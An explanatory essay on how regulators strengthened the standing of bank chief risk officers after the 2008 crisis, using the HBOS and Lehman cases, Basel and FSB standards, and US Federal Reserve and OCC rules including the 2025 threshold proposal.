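# Strengthening of bank chief risk officers after the 2008 financial crisis

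## Why bank risk officers lacked power before 2008

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the senior executive in charge of measuring and limiting a bank's risks. The CRO's unit does not earn revenue. Most large banks already had a CRO when the financial crisis of 2007–2008 began. Losses on American mortgages spread through the world's banks, ruined several of them and pushed governments into expensive rescues. Regulators concluded afterwards that risk officers had been too weak to restrain colleagues who profited from taking risks. They wrote rules that gave CROs direct access to the board of directors, gave the board control over their appointment, pay and removal, and required board risk committees and written limits on risk. The case for those rules rests on how banks make money and on what happened to risk officers who objected before the crisis.

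### Borrowed money and thin capital

A bank borrows from depositors and other lenders, mostly for short periods, and uses the money to make loans and buy securities that pay more interest than it owes. The owners' money, called capital, funds only a small part of the bank's assets. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets, funded by $95 of borrowing and $5 of capital. If it makes $1 a year after paying its lenders and staff, the owners earn 20% on their money. If they had put in $10 instead, they would earn roughly 10%, so owners prefer to keep capital low.

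Borrowing magnifies losses as much as gains. If a bank's capital equals 5% of its assets, a 5% fall in the value of those assets uses up the capital, and a larger fall leaves the bank owing more than it owns. Lehman Brothers, the New York investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off the worst phase of the crisis, had roughly $700 billion of assets and roughly $25 billion of capital, so a fall of less than 4% would have used up its capital. A bank can also run out of cash before its capital is gone, because lenders can withdraw their money faster than the bank can sell its loans. Rutledge (2009), writing as head of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, stressed in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis* that firms had depended on uninterrupted borrowing against collateral, often with very little capital.

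Shareholders do not bear the whole of a large loss, and this changes which risks they find attractive. Suppose the bank above can place a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $15. On average the bet loses $2.50. But the shareholders can lose only their $5, so they stand to gain $10 or lose $5 and come out $2.50 ahead on average. The other $10 of the bad outcome falls on whoever lent to the bank. Lenders who saw this coming would charge more or leave. Insured depositors have little reason to do either, since a public scheme repays them up to a ceiling whatever the bank does, and unless the scheme charges riskier banks more, it ends up subsidising the bet. (Lehman relied little on insured deposits. Many of its lenders held collateral, which also made them less watchful until they began to doubt what the collateral was worth.)

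Bonuses also encouraged bank staff to take risks. Before the crisis, banks commonly paid traders and lenders annual bonuses based on that year's results, but a bad loan could take several years to go wrong, after the bonus had been paid.

### The risk officer's place

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defense. Business units take risks and are supposed to manage them. Independent risk management, the CRO's unit, checks the business units, and no business-unit executive should oversee it. Internal audit checks both. The board of directors, which the shareholders elect, oversees all three and hires the chief executive. Many boards delegate the detailed work to a board risk committee, whose members approve risk policies and receive the CRO's reports. A public authority outside the bank carries out prudential supervision, which means it continually examines whether the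 bank is solvent and soundly run.

Histories of the profession usually credit James Lam as the first CRO. He took the title in 1993 at GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. The collapse of Barings in 1995 strengthened the case for the role, because a trader in Singapore had been able both to trade and to control the records of those trades. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which writes international bank standards, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital their trading required, provided they had a risk control unit that was independent of the traders and reported to senior management. Formal standards thus included the principle of independence a decade before the crisis, but they did not protect the risk officer from senior management.

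That gap matters because when a risk officer stops a bad deal, everybody can see the fee the bank gave up, but nobody sees the loss it avoided.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore, a barrister, became head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS in 2002. He was not a full CRO, and his post was below the board, where the chief financial officer answered for regulatory risk. According to Strategic Risk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*, Moore later wrote in evidence to a parliamentary committee that he had known the bank was growing too quickly, disliked challenge, and endangered financial stability and its customers. He also wrote that he had told the board to slow down.

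On 8 November 2004, HBOS told Moore that he would leave. The Independent reported that James Crosby, the chief executive, made the decision. By then Crosby also sat on the board of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised HBOS. The bank presented the departure as part of a restructuring that created a more senior post of group risk director. Moore complained to the FSA that the person chosen for the post lacked both risk management experience and integrity.

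The bank responded through its auditor, KPMG, whose staff spent about 80 hours interviewing 28 people. According to a statement the Financial Services Authority (2009) issued after Moore's evidence became public, KPMG found no evidence that the new director was unfit or that HBOS had dismissed Moore for doing the job too robustly, and it concluded that the reporting lines were appropriate. These findings can fairly be discounted somewhat because HBOS's audit committee commissioned the work from the bank's own auditor, although the FSA satisfied itself that the individuals were independent. KPMG also looked mainly at whether the new director was suitable and did not examine the wider system of risk control.

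The FSA asked HBOS for stronger controls in 2002. In December 2004, a month after Moore learned he was losing his job, it judged that the bank had made good progress but that the risk functions still needed more influence over the business. In June 2006 it warned HBOS that its growth strategy posed risks to the whole group, but the bank kept growing. Lloyds took HBOS over in an emergency deal in the autumn of 2008, and the merged bank received £17 billion of public money, The Independent reported. The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years* describes how Crosby resigned from the FSA in February 2009, as the regulator rejected Moore's claim that he lost his job for challenging the strategy.

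Moore's case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. His account of warning the board dates from after the collapse, and the FSA's chronology confirms only that he complained to the regulator once he knew he was leaving. City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports the structural point he made to a later parliamentary inquiry, that risk managers who report concerns to executives are reporting to the people responsible for growth. This point does not depend on who was right about his dismissal.

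### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

The record at Lehman is much fuller, because the bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate the failure and gave him the power to demand documents. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) described a firm that outwardly appeared to manage risk well. Madelyn Antoncic became its CRO in 2004. By 2008 the risk department had about 450 professionals and, as Valukas noted, one of the best reputations in the industry, though the top market-risk job was vacant throughout 2007 and 2008.

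A bank's risk appetite is the amount and types of risk its board allows it to take, and a risk limit is a numerical ceiling derived from that appetite. Lehman expressed its appetite as the amount it was prepared to lose in a year. At the end of 2006, its managers wanted room for more long-term investments, mainly commercial property and loans for corporate buyouts. Antoncic argued for raising the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Lehman raised it to $3.3 billion, apparently as a compromise with other senior managers, and changed its method of calculation to justify the figure.

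Lehman also stopped enforcing its cap on the size of single buyout loans, because the cap had lost it business. Antoncic and Alex Kirk, who ran the credit business, wanted to keep the cap, but Richard Fuld, the chief executive, and two other senior executives overruled them. By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals above the old loss threshold, some of them by a factor of six. When Antoncic told colleagues that the buyout loans had grown too large as a whole, one replied that he liked every deal on the table. She answered that he could like individual deals, but not all of them at once.

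In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest investment, a share in the roughly $22 billion purchase of Archstone, which owned apartment buildings. Risk managers told Valukas that they had minimal input. The deal was certain to put Lehman over its risk limit, but until August the firm left its main exposure, a $2.3 billion temporary equity stake, out of its risk calculation. The directors did not consider the purchase in advance, and management waited until 15 October to tell them that Lehman had been over its limit for more than four months. In January 2008 the firm raised the limit to $4 billion and backdated the change to early December, which erased the excess from that date. Valukas's financial advisers calculated that the limit would have been about $2.5 billion under the previous year's assumptions.

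Press reports before the bankruptcy said that Lehman had removed Antoncic in 2007 for opposing these investments, a claim Valukas mentioned only as a press report. Michael Gelband, head of the Fixed Income Division, had also opposed some of the buyout loans. Valukas was more definite about his case, writing that he lost his post in May 2007 partly because he was not expanding the business aggressively enough. Fuld gave a different account.

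Lehman's executives believed that the mortgage trouble would stay in the mortgage market and that Lehman could gain ground while rivals retreated, as it had in earlier slumps. Fuld saw the division's objections to buyout loans as a dispute over profits, because the division carried the loans on its books but received credit for only half the income. He later admitted that he had underestimated how severe the crisis would be and how far it would spread. Valukas found no risk management claims against the officers or directors that were worth taking to court. Delaware law protects business decisions that fall short of gross negligence, and it did not require managers to obey their own limits.

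After months of objections had failed to move him, Fuld responded to a clear estimate of what the buyout loans could lose. At the end of May, Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, whom Fuld had just promoted, showed him a calculation that the loans could lose $3.2 billion in a bad market. Fuld was surprised and concerned, and within a month Nagioff had permission to cut the commitments from $36 billion to $20 billion. But the change came late, and the firm signed another $25.4 billion before the business slowed in August.

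### What separated the banks that did better

Lehman and HBOS both failed, so their cases cannot show whether risk officers had more say at banks that survived. In the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), regulators from five countries compared eleven of the largest banks and securities firms. Most of the losses through the end of 2007 came from concentrated holdings of securities based on American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). Some firms had kept far more of these securities than their understanding of the risk justified.

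The firms that avoided this looked at their exposures across the whole company and shared information between units. Their senior managers argued with one another and judged for themselves what complex securities were worth, both before and during the turmoil. These firms used several measures of the same risk and changed the assumptions when conditions changed. They also controlled the balance sheet and cash more tightly, often by having the treasury, which raises the bank's funds, work closely with risk managers.

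The practices listed in the Senior Supervisors Group's first report concern conversation and habits more than anyone's rank. The group's second report, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), dealt more directly with power. It covered weak direction by boards, vague statements of risk appetite and pay that worked against control, and it criticised arrangements that gave risk-takers status and influence at the expense of risk managers. Both reports rest on supervisors' judgments, drawn largely from discussions with the firms. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged whose practices were good, so the influence of hindsight is hard to rule out.

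### Two diagnoses

Reformers believed that risk officers had the necessary information but lacked the rank, access and job security to influence decisions. Lehman fits this account well. Valukas (2010), in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, told Congress that the firm's models had given accurate warnings, that management had changed the limits to suit its business goals, and that the risk function had reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007. This diagnosis seemed to call for more board involvement. In Britain, Walker (2009), in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, proposed that the board decide a chief risk officer's tenure and pay. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for board risk committees at large banking companies.

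Lehman's regular stress tests, which estimate losses under severe market conditions, left out commercial property and private equity. In 2008, its risk staff ran trial versions that included those assets. One showed a loss of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion, compared with less than $4 billion in the tests that the firm shared with its regulator. The trial results never reached senior management.

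A competing explanation is that boards and shareholders wanted the risk. Thin capital gives them a reason to, and some of the Lehman evidence supports this view. Management clearly told the directors more than once that the firm was taking on more risk in order to grow. The directors generally told Valukas that they would have liked more detail about significant and lasting breaches, but would not necessarily have acted on it. Gelband had the rank that Antoncic supposedly lacked and ran a division that earned money, but neither protected him. If this explanation is right, giving risk officers direct access to the board does little good, because the directors have already heard the warning and accepted the risk, and any restraint has to come from outside the bank. At Lehman, the Securities and Exchange Commission was responsible for providing it. In October 2007 its staff learned that the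 firm was more than 20% over its risk limit, and asked only whether the breach had been reported through the proper channels.

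## What international standards require of a chief risk officer

The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) took up the first of these diagnoses, that risk officers lacked standing, and set out what a CRO's position should look like. The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. The FSB, which the G20 governments created in 2009, also includes finance ministries and market regulators. Neither has legal power over any bank, so a bank has to follow their texts only after its own country's authorities have put them into law, regulation or supervisory policy.

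The provisions on CROs are soft even by the standards of these bodies. The Committee's members have agreed to apply its minimum capital requirements to their internationally active banks, and the Committee checks whether they have adopted them. Its corporate governance principles have the lower status of guidelines. In the Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026), which collects the current text, it leaves each country to apply the governance provisions as its authorities see fit, and it exempts guidelines from the checks. (A separate set of Core Principles for supervisors, against which the IMF and the World Bank do assess countries, has a brief requirement that larger banks have a CRO.)

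Some countries have made the wording stricter. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Independent Risk Management Function and Chief Risk Officer* (2018) closely follows the Committee's sentences on a CRO's dismissal but changes "should" to "must". In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote its own guidelines for the largest ones. A federal statute allows the OCC to enforce them (OCC, 2014).

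### The Basel provisions and their purposes

The Basel Committee published its first post-crisis governance principles in 2010. In 2015 it replaced them with *Corporate governance principles for banks*, which gave more guidance on the three lines of defense and on how boards should oversee risk. Its main provision on the CRO, unchanged since then, is that banks should have an independent risk function under a CRO with enough stature, independence, resources and access to the board.

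Large, complex and internationally active banks should have one senior manager, the CRO, responsible for risk across the group. Otherwise several risk officers can each accept an amount of risk that looks reasonable without anyone adding up the total. The CRO should also have enough rank and authority that the head of a business cannot ignore an objection. The Committee wants the CRO to take part in strategic planning, decisions on new products and the design of pay, so that managers don't consult the CRO only after they have made up their minds, as Lehman's managers did over Archstone.

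A senior CRO can do little without enough staff. The Committee asks banks to have enough risk managers who know the bank's markets and products, and to have the board or its risk committee approve the CRO's budget. Otherwise, management could keep the CRO but shrink the department. An item in Compliance Week's *All Chief Risk Officer articles* describes how Lloyds, which took over HBOS, cut risk jobs after an internal review reportedly found that the function was a "blocker" to its strategic plans. Such a cut may be justified, but it should at least require the board's approval.

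The CRO should not manage any business that earns revenue, and the pay of risk staff should not depend on the businesses they oversee. A CRO who ran a trading desk would be judging their own trades. The Basel Committee points out a subtler conflict for CROs who sit on their bank's committee for approving large loans, since they may later have to criticise a loan they voted for. Some banks therefore give the CRO only a veto, which lets the CRO block a loan without ever having to endorse one.

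The CRO should also not serve as chief operating officer, chief financial officer or head of audit, a practice called "dual hatting". A chief financial officer has earnings targets to meet and a chief operating officer has a business to run, so either may want a deal that a risk officer should stop. The Committee accepts combined roles at smaller banks that cannot avoid them, provided the roles are compatible. Compliance Week also lists Banner Bank, a regional American bank that made its CRO chief operating officer as well.

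The CRO should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet directors without executives present. If every warning passes through the chief executive, the chief executive can soften or withhold it, as Lehman's management withheld news of the breach of its risk limit. The meetings are private because few people will contradict their boss in front of the board. The Committee also wants the risk committee to have a majority of independent members and an independent chair who does not chair the full board, because a CRO would find it harder to raise a complaint about management with a committee close to management.

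Finally, the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, pay and dismissal, and any other change to the position. This stops a chief executive from dismissing an awkward CRO unilaterally. When a bank removes its CRO, it should announce this publicly to alert investors and depositors. It should also discuss the reasons with its supervisor, but need not make them public.

A bank can avoid the disclosure rule by pressing its CRO to resign, because the rule applies only to a CRO whom the bank removes. The bank can then announce the departure in a friendly press release, and a supervisor who wanted to know more would have to ask.

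### What the FSB found in 2013

The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (February 2013) compared practice before and after the crisis. The FSB sent questionnaires to the authorities in its 24 member jurisdictions and to 36 banks and broker-dealers that those authorities considered significant. Seventeen of the 36 were on the FSB's list of global systemically important institutions, whose failure could damage the world's financial system.

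National rules were less common the more directly they dealt with conflict between the CRO and management. Twenty-one of the 24 jurisdictions required the CRO or the risk function to be independent, at least at large banks. Ten required the CRO to report to the board and have direct access to it. Seven explicitly expected the CRO to be able to challenge management's decisions. The FSB named only Singapore as expecting the board to approve a CRO's dismissal.

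Banks had often gone further than their regulators asked, perhaps because they needed to regain market confidence. Before the crisis, the risk officer for a region or business line had often reported to its head. Many banks had since moved these officers under a group CRO. Almost all the banks now had a CRO with firm-wide responsibility, and at most of them the CRO reported to the chief executive, which the FSB considered a major improvement.

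Most of the remaining gaps concerned the CRO's relationship with the board. Only a few banks required the CRO to report directly to the board. Many others told the FSB that their CRO could "access" the board, but the FSB could not establish what this meant in practice. Few banks involved the chair of the risk committee in assessing the CRO's performance, and few required a formal opinion from the CRO on a planned merger. At some banks the CRO reported to the chief financial officer, and in a few cases one person held both jobs. Some banks let the chief financial officer run the treasury without oversight from the CRO.

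The FSB also asked supervisors to grade their own country's banks in seven areas. These are the shares that met every criterion:

| Area | All 36 firms | Advanced economies | Emerging and developing economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to risk governance | 67% | 76% | 45% |
| Responsibilities of the board | 78% | 84% | 64% |
| Responsibilities of the risk committee | 53% | 52% | 55% |
| Governance of the board and risk committee | 58% | 64% | 45% |
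| Information given to the board and risk committee | 58% | 60% | 55% |
| Risk management function | 53% | 60% | 36% |
| Independent assessment of risk governance | 67% | 72% | 55% |

Banks did best at defining the board's responsibilities, which the FSB thought comparatively easy. Nearly half fell short on the risk function, and the systemically important institutions did no better than the group as a whole.

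I would not read the 53% as a measure of how many CROs had real power.

The risk function was graded on more than a dozen criteria, including stress tests and the adequacy of computer systems, so a bank with a strong CRO but poor data could fail. Supervisors were also grading banks they oversaw. The FSB had no matching grades for 2007, so its account of what had improved is based on the banks' own answers, which their supervisors reviewed.

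The review ended with a recommendation that the Basel Committee and other standard setters revisit their principles, and the Committee revised its own in 2015. Its current criteria for a risk committee closely match the FSB's list of sound practices.

### How common the arrangements are now

The CRO post has become universal among large institutions. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that 86% of institutions surveyed by the consultancy Deloitte had a CRO in 2010, up from 73% in 2008. Deloitte's *Global risk management survey, 12th edition* covered 57 financial institutions worldwide in 2020 and found that all of them had one.

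Reporting lines have changed less evenly. Deloitte found that the share of institutions whose CRO reported to the chief executive rose from 32% in 2002 to 75% in 2016, while the share whose CRO reported to the board rose from 32% to 52%. In 2020 the figures were 70% and 53%. The sample includes insurers and differs from one edition to the next, so small changes mean little. Still, only about half of these institutions had the direct line to the board that the Basel Committee recommends. About 63% said their boards were responsible for holding private sessions with the CRO. Deloitte sells advice on risk management, so it has an interest in finding room for improvement.

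The newest figures are from Bank Director's *2026 Risk Survey* (2026), which covered 257 directors and executives at US banks with less than $100 billion of assets and was sponsored by the accounting and advisory firm Baker Tilly. Only 54% said in January 2026 that their bank had a CRO. Of those, 81% said the CRO reported directly to the chief executive, 65% said the CRO dealt with the board at every meeting, and another 27% said quarterly. About four-fifths of the respondents worked at banks with less than $5 billion of assets, which are not the banks the Committee mainly had in mind.

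Even where these smaller banks have a CRO, that person may not oversee their main risk. 60% of Bank Director's respondents named credit among their top concerns, but only 21% of those with a CRO said the chief credit officer reported to the CRO.

Risk teams at larger banks may soon have tighter resources. In late 2025, the accounting firm EY and the Institute of International Finance, an industry trade association, surveyed 101 banks in 31 countries for *Shifting priorities*. The survey found that 49% expected to add risk staff over the next three years, down from 68% a year earlier, while the share expecting cuts rose from 16% to 30%. EY attributed the slowdown partly to AI taking over routine work.

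### Whether supervisors can judge stature

An examiner can confirm from documents that a CRO has no second job, that the risk committee approved the CRO's pay, and that the committee met privately with the CRO. Stature is much harder to document because it depends on whether the people who run trading and lending change their plans when the CRO objects. A bank can meet every formal requirement and still have a CRO who never objects if its board approves a candidate the chief executive finds comfortable.

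HBOS had something of this problem in 2004. It replaced Moore's post with a more senior one, which looks like progress on any list of good practice, but the reporting lines could not have settled the dispute over whether the new director was fit for the job.

The FSB's 36 firms included Wells Fargo and Credit Suisse. US regulators fined Wells Fargo in 2016 because its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. Credit Suisse lost more than $5 billion when a single client collapsed in 2021, and the bank had to sell itself to UBS in 2023. The FSB published grades only for groups of firms, so outsiders cannot check whether either bank had passed.

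The Basel Committee says supervisors should judge how well the arrangements work as well as whether they exist. They should interview directors and staff, meet the risk function regularly, and look at how information reaches the board and what the bank does about serious problems. The Committee accepts that this requires qualitative judgment. When supervisors find a weakness, they should be able to make the bank change its practices, or even its directors and managers, by a set date.

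That is a sensible answer, but it makes the design depend on supervisors' willingness to act on an impression. A supervisor who thinks a CRO is too meek, at a bank with all the right committees and charters, has little evidence to cite if the bank disagrees. In 2013 the FSB found that several authorities met boards only once a year or as needed, and that some supervisors with the power to fine banks lacked the will to use it. More recently, 35% of Bank Director's respondents with a recent examination thought their examiner was less experienced than earlier ones, and 38% thought their main regulator was short of staff or other resources. Bankers are not neutral judges of their examiners, but saying that the regulator has too few people does not especially serve their own interests.

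Supervisors could get firmer evidence by asking for a list of decisions the CRO opposed and what the bank did in each case. At Lehman, the list would have included raising the risk limit and dropping the cap on buyout loans, both of which the bank did over the objections of its CRO, Antoncic.

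## Reporting lines to the board in United States rules

Two American agencies separately turned parts of the international principles into enforceable rules. The Federal Reserve regulates bank holding companies, which control one or more banks, and the OCC regulates national banks, which operate under a federal charter. A large American group usually includes both. JPMorgan Chase & Co., for example, is a holding company whose main subsidiary is a national bank. One person can serve as CRO of both, but the two sets of rules differ on whether a chief executive acting alone can dismiss that person.

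### The Federal Reserve's rule for holding companies

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve to make publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets set up a board risk committee. At least one member had to have managed risk at large, complex firms, and Congress let the Federal Reserve decide how many had to be independent directors. The subsection does not mention a CRO. The Federal Reserve added that requirement in 2014, using a broader power in section 165 to set risk management standards for larger companies. The main provision is section 252.33 of Regulation YY.

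Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements*, the risk committee approves the company's risk policies and oversees how the company carries them out worldwide. It may have no other function, so a company cannot merge it with the audit or finance committee. It must report directly to the full board, meet at least quarterly and keep full records of its work, including its decisions about risk.

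The committee's chair must be an independent director, which excludes anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years or whose close relative has been one of its executive officers in that time. At least one member must have experience with the risks of large, complex financial firms. The other members need not be independent, so the requirement is weaker than the Basel Committee's recommendation of an independent majority.

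The company must also appoint a CRO with similar experience. The CRO oversees the setting of risk limits for the whole company, checks that business units keep to them, and tests the company's risk controls. The CRO must report weaknesses and new risks to the committee, which receives a report at least quarterly. The CRO is also responsible for resolving weaknesses promptly, which is awkward. If a lending business keeps poor records of its collateral, the CRO can report the problem, but the people who have to fix it don't work for the CRO.

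The company must ensure that the CRO's pay is consistent with giving an objective assessment of the company's risks. A bonus tied to one trading desk's profits would fail that test, but one tied to the whole company's share price is harder to judge, and the rule does not specify who should decide.

The CRO must report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. Reporting to the chief executive keeps the CRO among the people who plan the company's business. Reporting to the committee might have helped at Lehman. Its directors would probably have learned of the breached risk limit sooner from a quarterly CRO report, provided the CRO included it.

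### No vote on dismissal

Section 252.33 does not require the board or the risk committee to approve the CRO's appointment, pay or removal. A chief executive could dismiss a CRO a week after an unwelcome report to the committee without breaking any specific term of the section.

The Federal Reserve would still have grounds to object, because the section requires the company to have processes that keep its risk function independent. But examiners would have to establish why the CRO left, and the company would have its own explanation, as HBOS did when Moore lost his job. With a consent requirement, they would only need to check whether the directors had voted. The section also sets no deadline for replacing a CRO who leaves.

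### Which holding companies the rule covers

The 2014 rule required publicly traded companies with $10 billion to $50 billion of assets to have a risk committee, and companies with $50 billion or more to have both a committee and a CRO. In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the threshold for mandatory risk committees to $50 billion. It also raised the general threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply those standards to companies with at least $100 billion where it saw a need. The Federal Reserve used this power in 2019 to keep section 252.33 in force for companies with $100 billion or more.

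| Assets of the holding company | 2014 rule | 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $50 billion | Risk committee, if publicly traded | No requirement |
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Risk committee and CRO | Risk committee |
| $100 billion or more | Risk committee and CRO | Risk committee and CRO |

A company that grows past $100 billion has about a year to comply. The requirements lapse only after a company has stayed below $100 billion for four consecutive quarters. Economists can compare banks on either side of the thresholds to test whether the rule reduced risk.

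### What the OCC added for national banks

In 2010, the OCC began telling large national banks informally, through its examiners, that it expected better risk management. In 2014, it turned these expectations into written guidelines, known as the heightened standards, for banks with at least $50 billion of assets.

Banks objected that their parent companies already had risk departments, so a second set of arrangements would waste money. The OCC (2014) replied that during the crisis some parent companies had tracked risk by line of business rather than by legal entity, so neither the OCC nor some of the boards could tell how much risk a particular national bank was carrying. It added that some parents had pushed their banks into unacceptable risks and then could not afford to support them. The OCC therefore wanted each bank's risks to be visible separately. But a bank that holds at least 95%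 of its parent's assets may use the parent's arrangements if they meet the standards.

The OCC's guidelines call the CRO a Chief Risk Executive, defined as someone who leads an independent risk management unit and ranks one level below the chief executive. No business unit executive may oversee the risk unit, so a covered national bank could not adopt an arrangement like Lehman's.

A bank may have several Chief Risk Executives, for example one for credit and another for trading. Some commenters told the OCC that a single executive was needed to see all of the bank's risks together, while others thought that two or three would give the board more points of view. The OCC let each bank decide, provided that a bank with several executives combines their work into one view of its total risk.

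The executive must have unrestricted access to the board and its committees to raise risks and problems. The board or its risk committee must approve the executive's appointment, removal and annual pay. The requirement that directors approve a dismissal, known as removal protection, is the main thing the OCC's guidelines add to the Federal Reserve's rule.

How much the provision protects the CRO depends on the directors. The guidelines call for at least two independent directors on the bank's board, so most of the others may be executives of the bank or its parent. A chief executive who also leads the board will often get consent to remove the CRO, but must still give a reason to people who may already have heard the CRO's side. The provision covers removals, so it gives less protection to a CRO who resigns under pressure.

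Chief executives also keep most of their ordinary authority over the CRO. The OCC's first draft had them overseeing the CRO's daily activities, including budget and staffing. One commenter objected that this would draw chief executives too far into the details. The OCC dropped the wording from the final version because readers might misinterpret it. It also reasoned that ranking the CRO directly below the chief executive already implied that chief executives would supervise the CRO much as they do other senior managers. Unlike the Basel Committee, the OCC does not ask the board to approve the CRO's budget. It only expects directors to ask whether a lack of resources is holding the risk unit back.

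### A dispute over office loans

The guidelines also specify when risk managers should take a disagreement to the directors. Suppose the property lending business of a national bank wants to lend another $5 billion to office developers. The loans would earn $75 million a year after costs. The head of the business expects to lose 2% of the money, or $100 million, in a recession. The Chief Risk Executive expects to lose 10%, or $500 million, because many of the tenants' leases expire in the same two years. A recession would cost the bank a little over a year's profit from the loans on the first estimate, and almost seven years' profit on the second.

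If the two executives fail to settle the matter themselves, the OCC expects the chief executive to decide. The risk unit should also report any significant difference between its assessment and a business unit's to both the chief executive and the board or its risk committee. The directors therefore learn of the dispute even if the chief executive would rather keep it among managers.

If the chief executive sides with the lending business, the Chief Risk Executive should report their disagreement with the chief executive to the board or its risk committee. The risk unit should also report to them if the chief executive breaks the bank's risk rules or lets a business unit break them. For example, it should tell the directors if the new loans exceeded a limit derived from the bank's risk appetite and the chief executive did nothing.

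The guidelines do not give the Chief Risk Executive a veto. Directors may oppose a management decision that would take the bank beyond its risk appetite or endanger its soundness, but if they do nothing, management can carry it out.

A duty to report may help the CRO more than a right to speak would, because a CRO who must go over the chief executive's head can cite the guidelines and is less likely to look disloyal. Examiners can also check whether the CRO fulfilled the duty. If the office loans go bad and the committee's minutes record no dispute, they can ask why.

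A compromise is harder to handle. Suppose the chief executive cuts the plan to $3 billion and asks the Chief Risk Executive to consider the matter closed, but the risk unit estimates that the loans could still lose $300 million. The OCC did not set a numerical threshold for "significant", so the Chief Risk Executive has to decide whether the remaining difference justifies confronting the chief executive. Antoncic's dispute with her colleagues over Lehman's risk limit apparently ended in a compromise of this kind.

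### How the OCC enforces a guideline

The heightened standards have more legal force than ordinary agency guidance, which banks can often treat as advice. The OCC issued them under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which authorises it to set safety standards for banks by regulation or guideline. The OCC must demand a corrective plan from a bank that fails to meet a regulation under section 39, but it may choose whether to demand one when a bank fails to meet a guideline. It chose guidelines in 2014 because it wanted this discretion.

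If a bank dismisses its Chief Risk Executive without asking the board, the OCC can send it a notice of deficiency, and the bank then has 30 days to submit a corrective plan. If the bank submits no acceptable plan, or fails to carry out its plan, the OCC can announce that it intends to issue an order. The bank has 14 days to respond, after which the OCC can issue the order, drop the matter or ask for more information. The OCC can also issue an order without warning, in which case the bank can appeal and the OCC has 60 days to decide.

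An order is public, and the OCC can enforce it through a federal court or with fines. Few banks would want to face one over a matter of procedure, so the threat probably has some effect. But the process is slow and addresses the bank's future conduct. It gives a dismissed officer no right to reinstatement, and the OCC can choose at the outset not to act.

The Financial Services Forum (2026), which represents the eight largest American banking groups, complained that the use of section 39 lets the OCC act over a breach of procedure that poses no financial danger. In August 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. The Forum had asked for the same test to apply to any action based on the heightened standards.

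### The proposal to exempt most large banks

On 23 December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed to raise the threshold for the heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. By the OCC's count, the number of covered banks would fall from 38 to 8, or from 31 to 5 if banks in the same group are counted as one. The Woodstock Institute, a non-profit that works on fair lending, said in its *Comment letter* that the number would fall from 45 banks to 4. The OCC would keep its power to apply the standards to a smaller bank with unusually complex or risky operations, but it expects to use that power only in extraordinary circumstances.

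The OCC gave the "extreme prescriptiveness" of the guidelines as its main reason. Its examples included the rule on when risk managers should report to the chief executive and the board, the same rule that would bring the office loan dispute to the directors. It also cited the detailed rules on breaches of risk limits, director training and the many documents that boards must approve. The OCC argued that without these rules, banks could design arrangements that suited their own business and try new technology, and directors could spend more time on strategy and serious risks. It also argued that it could move examiners to the largest banks, and that those who stayed with the exempted banks could focus on financial risks instead of paperwork.

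This complaint is partly persuasive, because a director who spends a meeting approving a talent management programme has less time to ask about office loans. But it applies to some provisions more than others. Voting on whether to dismiss the CRO takes directors a few minutes every few years, and the OCC could have kept that requirement for every covered bank while dropping the talent programme. It did ask the public whether some provisions should still apply to the exempted banks.

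The paperwork is also modest for a bank with more than $50 billion of assets. The OCC estimated that record-keeping under the guidelines takes 3,776 hours per bank, or about two employees working for a year. This excludes the time that directors and executives spend on the process, which is banks' main complaint.

In 2014, the OCC set the threshold at $50 billion because regulators already used that figure to separate larger, more complex banks from smaller ones. One commenter had suggested $250 billion. In 2025, the OCC first considered $500 billion, then settled on $700 billion to match a recent capital rule for the largest banking groups. Neither threshold came from a study of the size at which a bank starts to need a protected CRO.

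### What the comment letters argued

Banking Dive counted 19 comment letters by the deadline in early March 2026. Groups representing large and mid-sized banks supported the higher threshold, and most wanted the OCC to abolish the standards or turn them into advice. The Financial Services Forum argued that if prescriptive rules waste a $600 billion bank's time, they also waste a $3 trillion bank's time. Its members would still have to follow Regulation YY and other OCC guidance.

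Community banks disagreed with the larger ones. In its *Letter to the OCC Regarding Its Proposal to Modify the Threshold* (2026), the Independent Community Bankers of America called for a threshold of $100 billion. Its members are too small to fall under the standards, and they compete with the banks that would gain from the change. But they would also suffer if a large bank failed, since all insured banks pay into the deposit insurance fund.

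The community bankers cited TD, a bank with about $400 billion of assets whose controls against money laundering had failed badly. The example is evidence that banks of this size can have serious weaknesses, but TD's national bank was already subject to the heightened standards, which had not prevented the failure.

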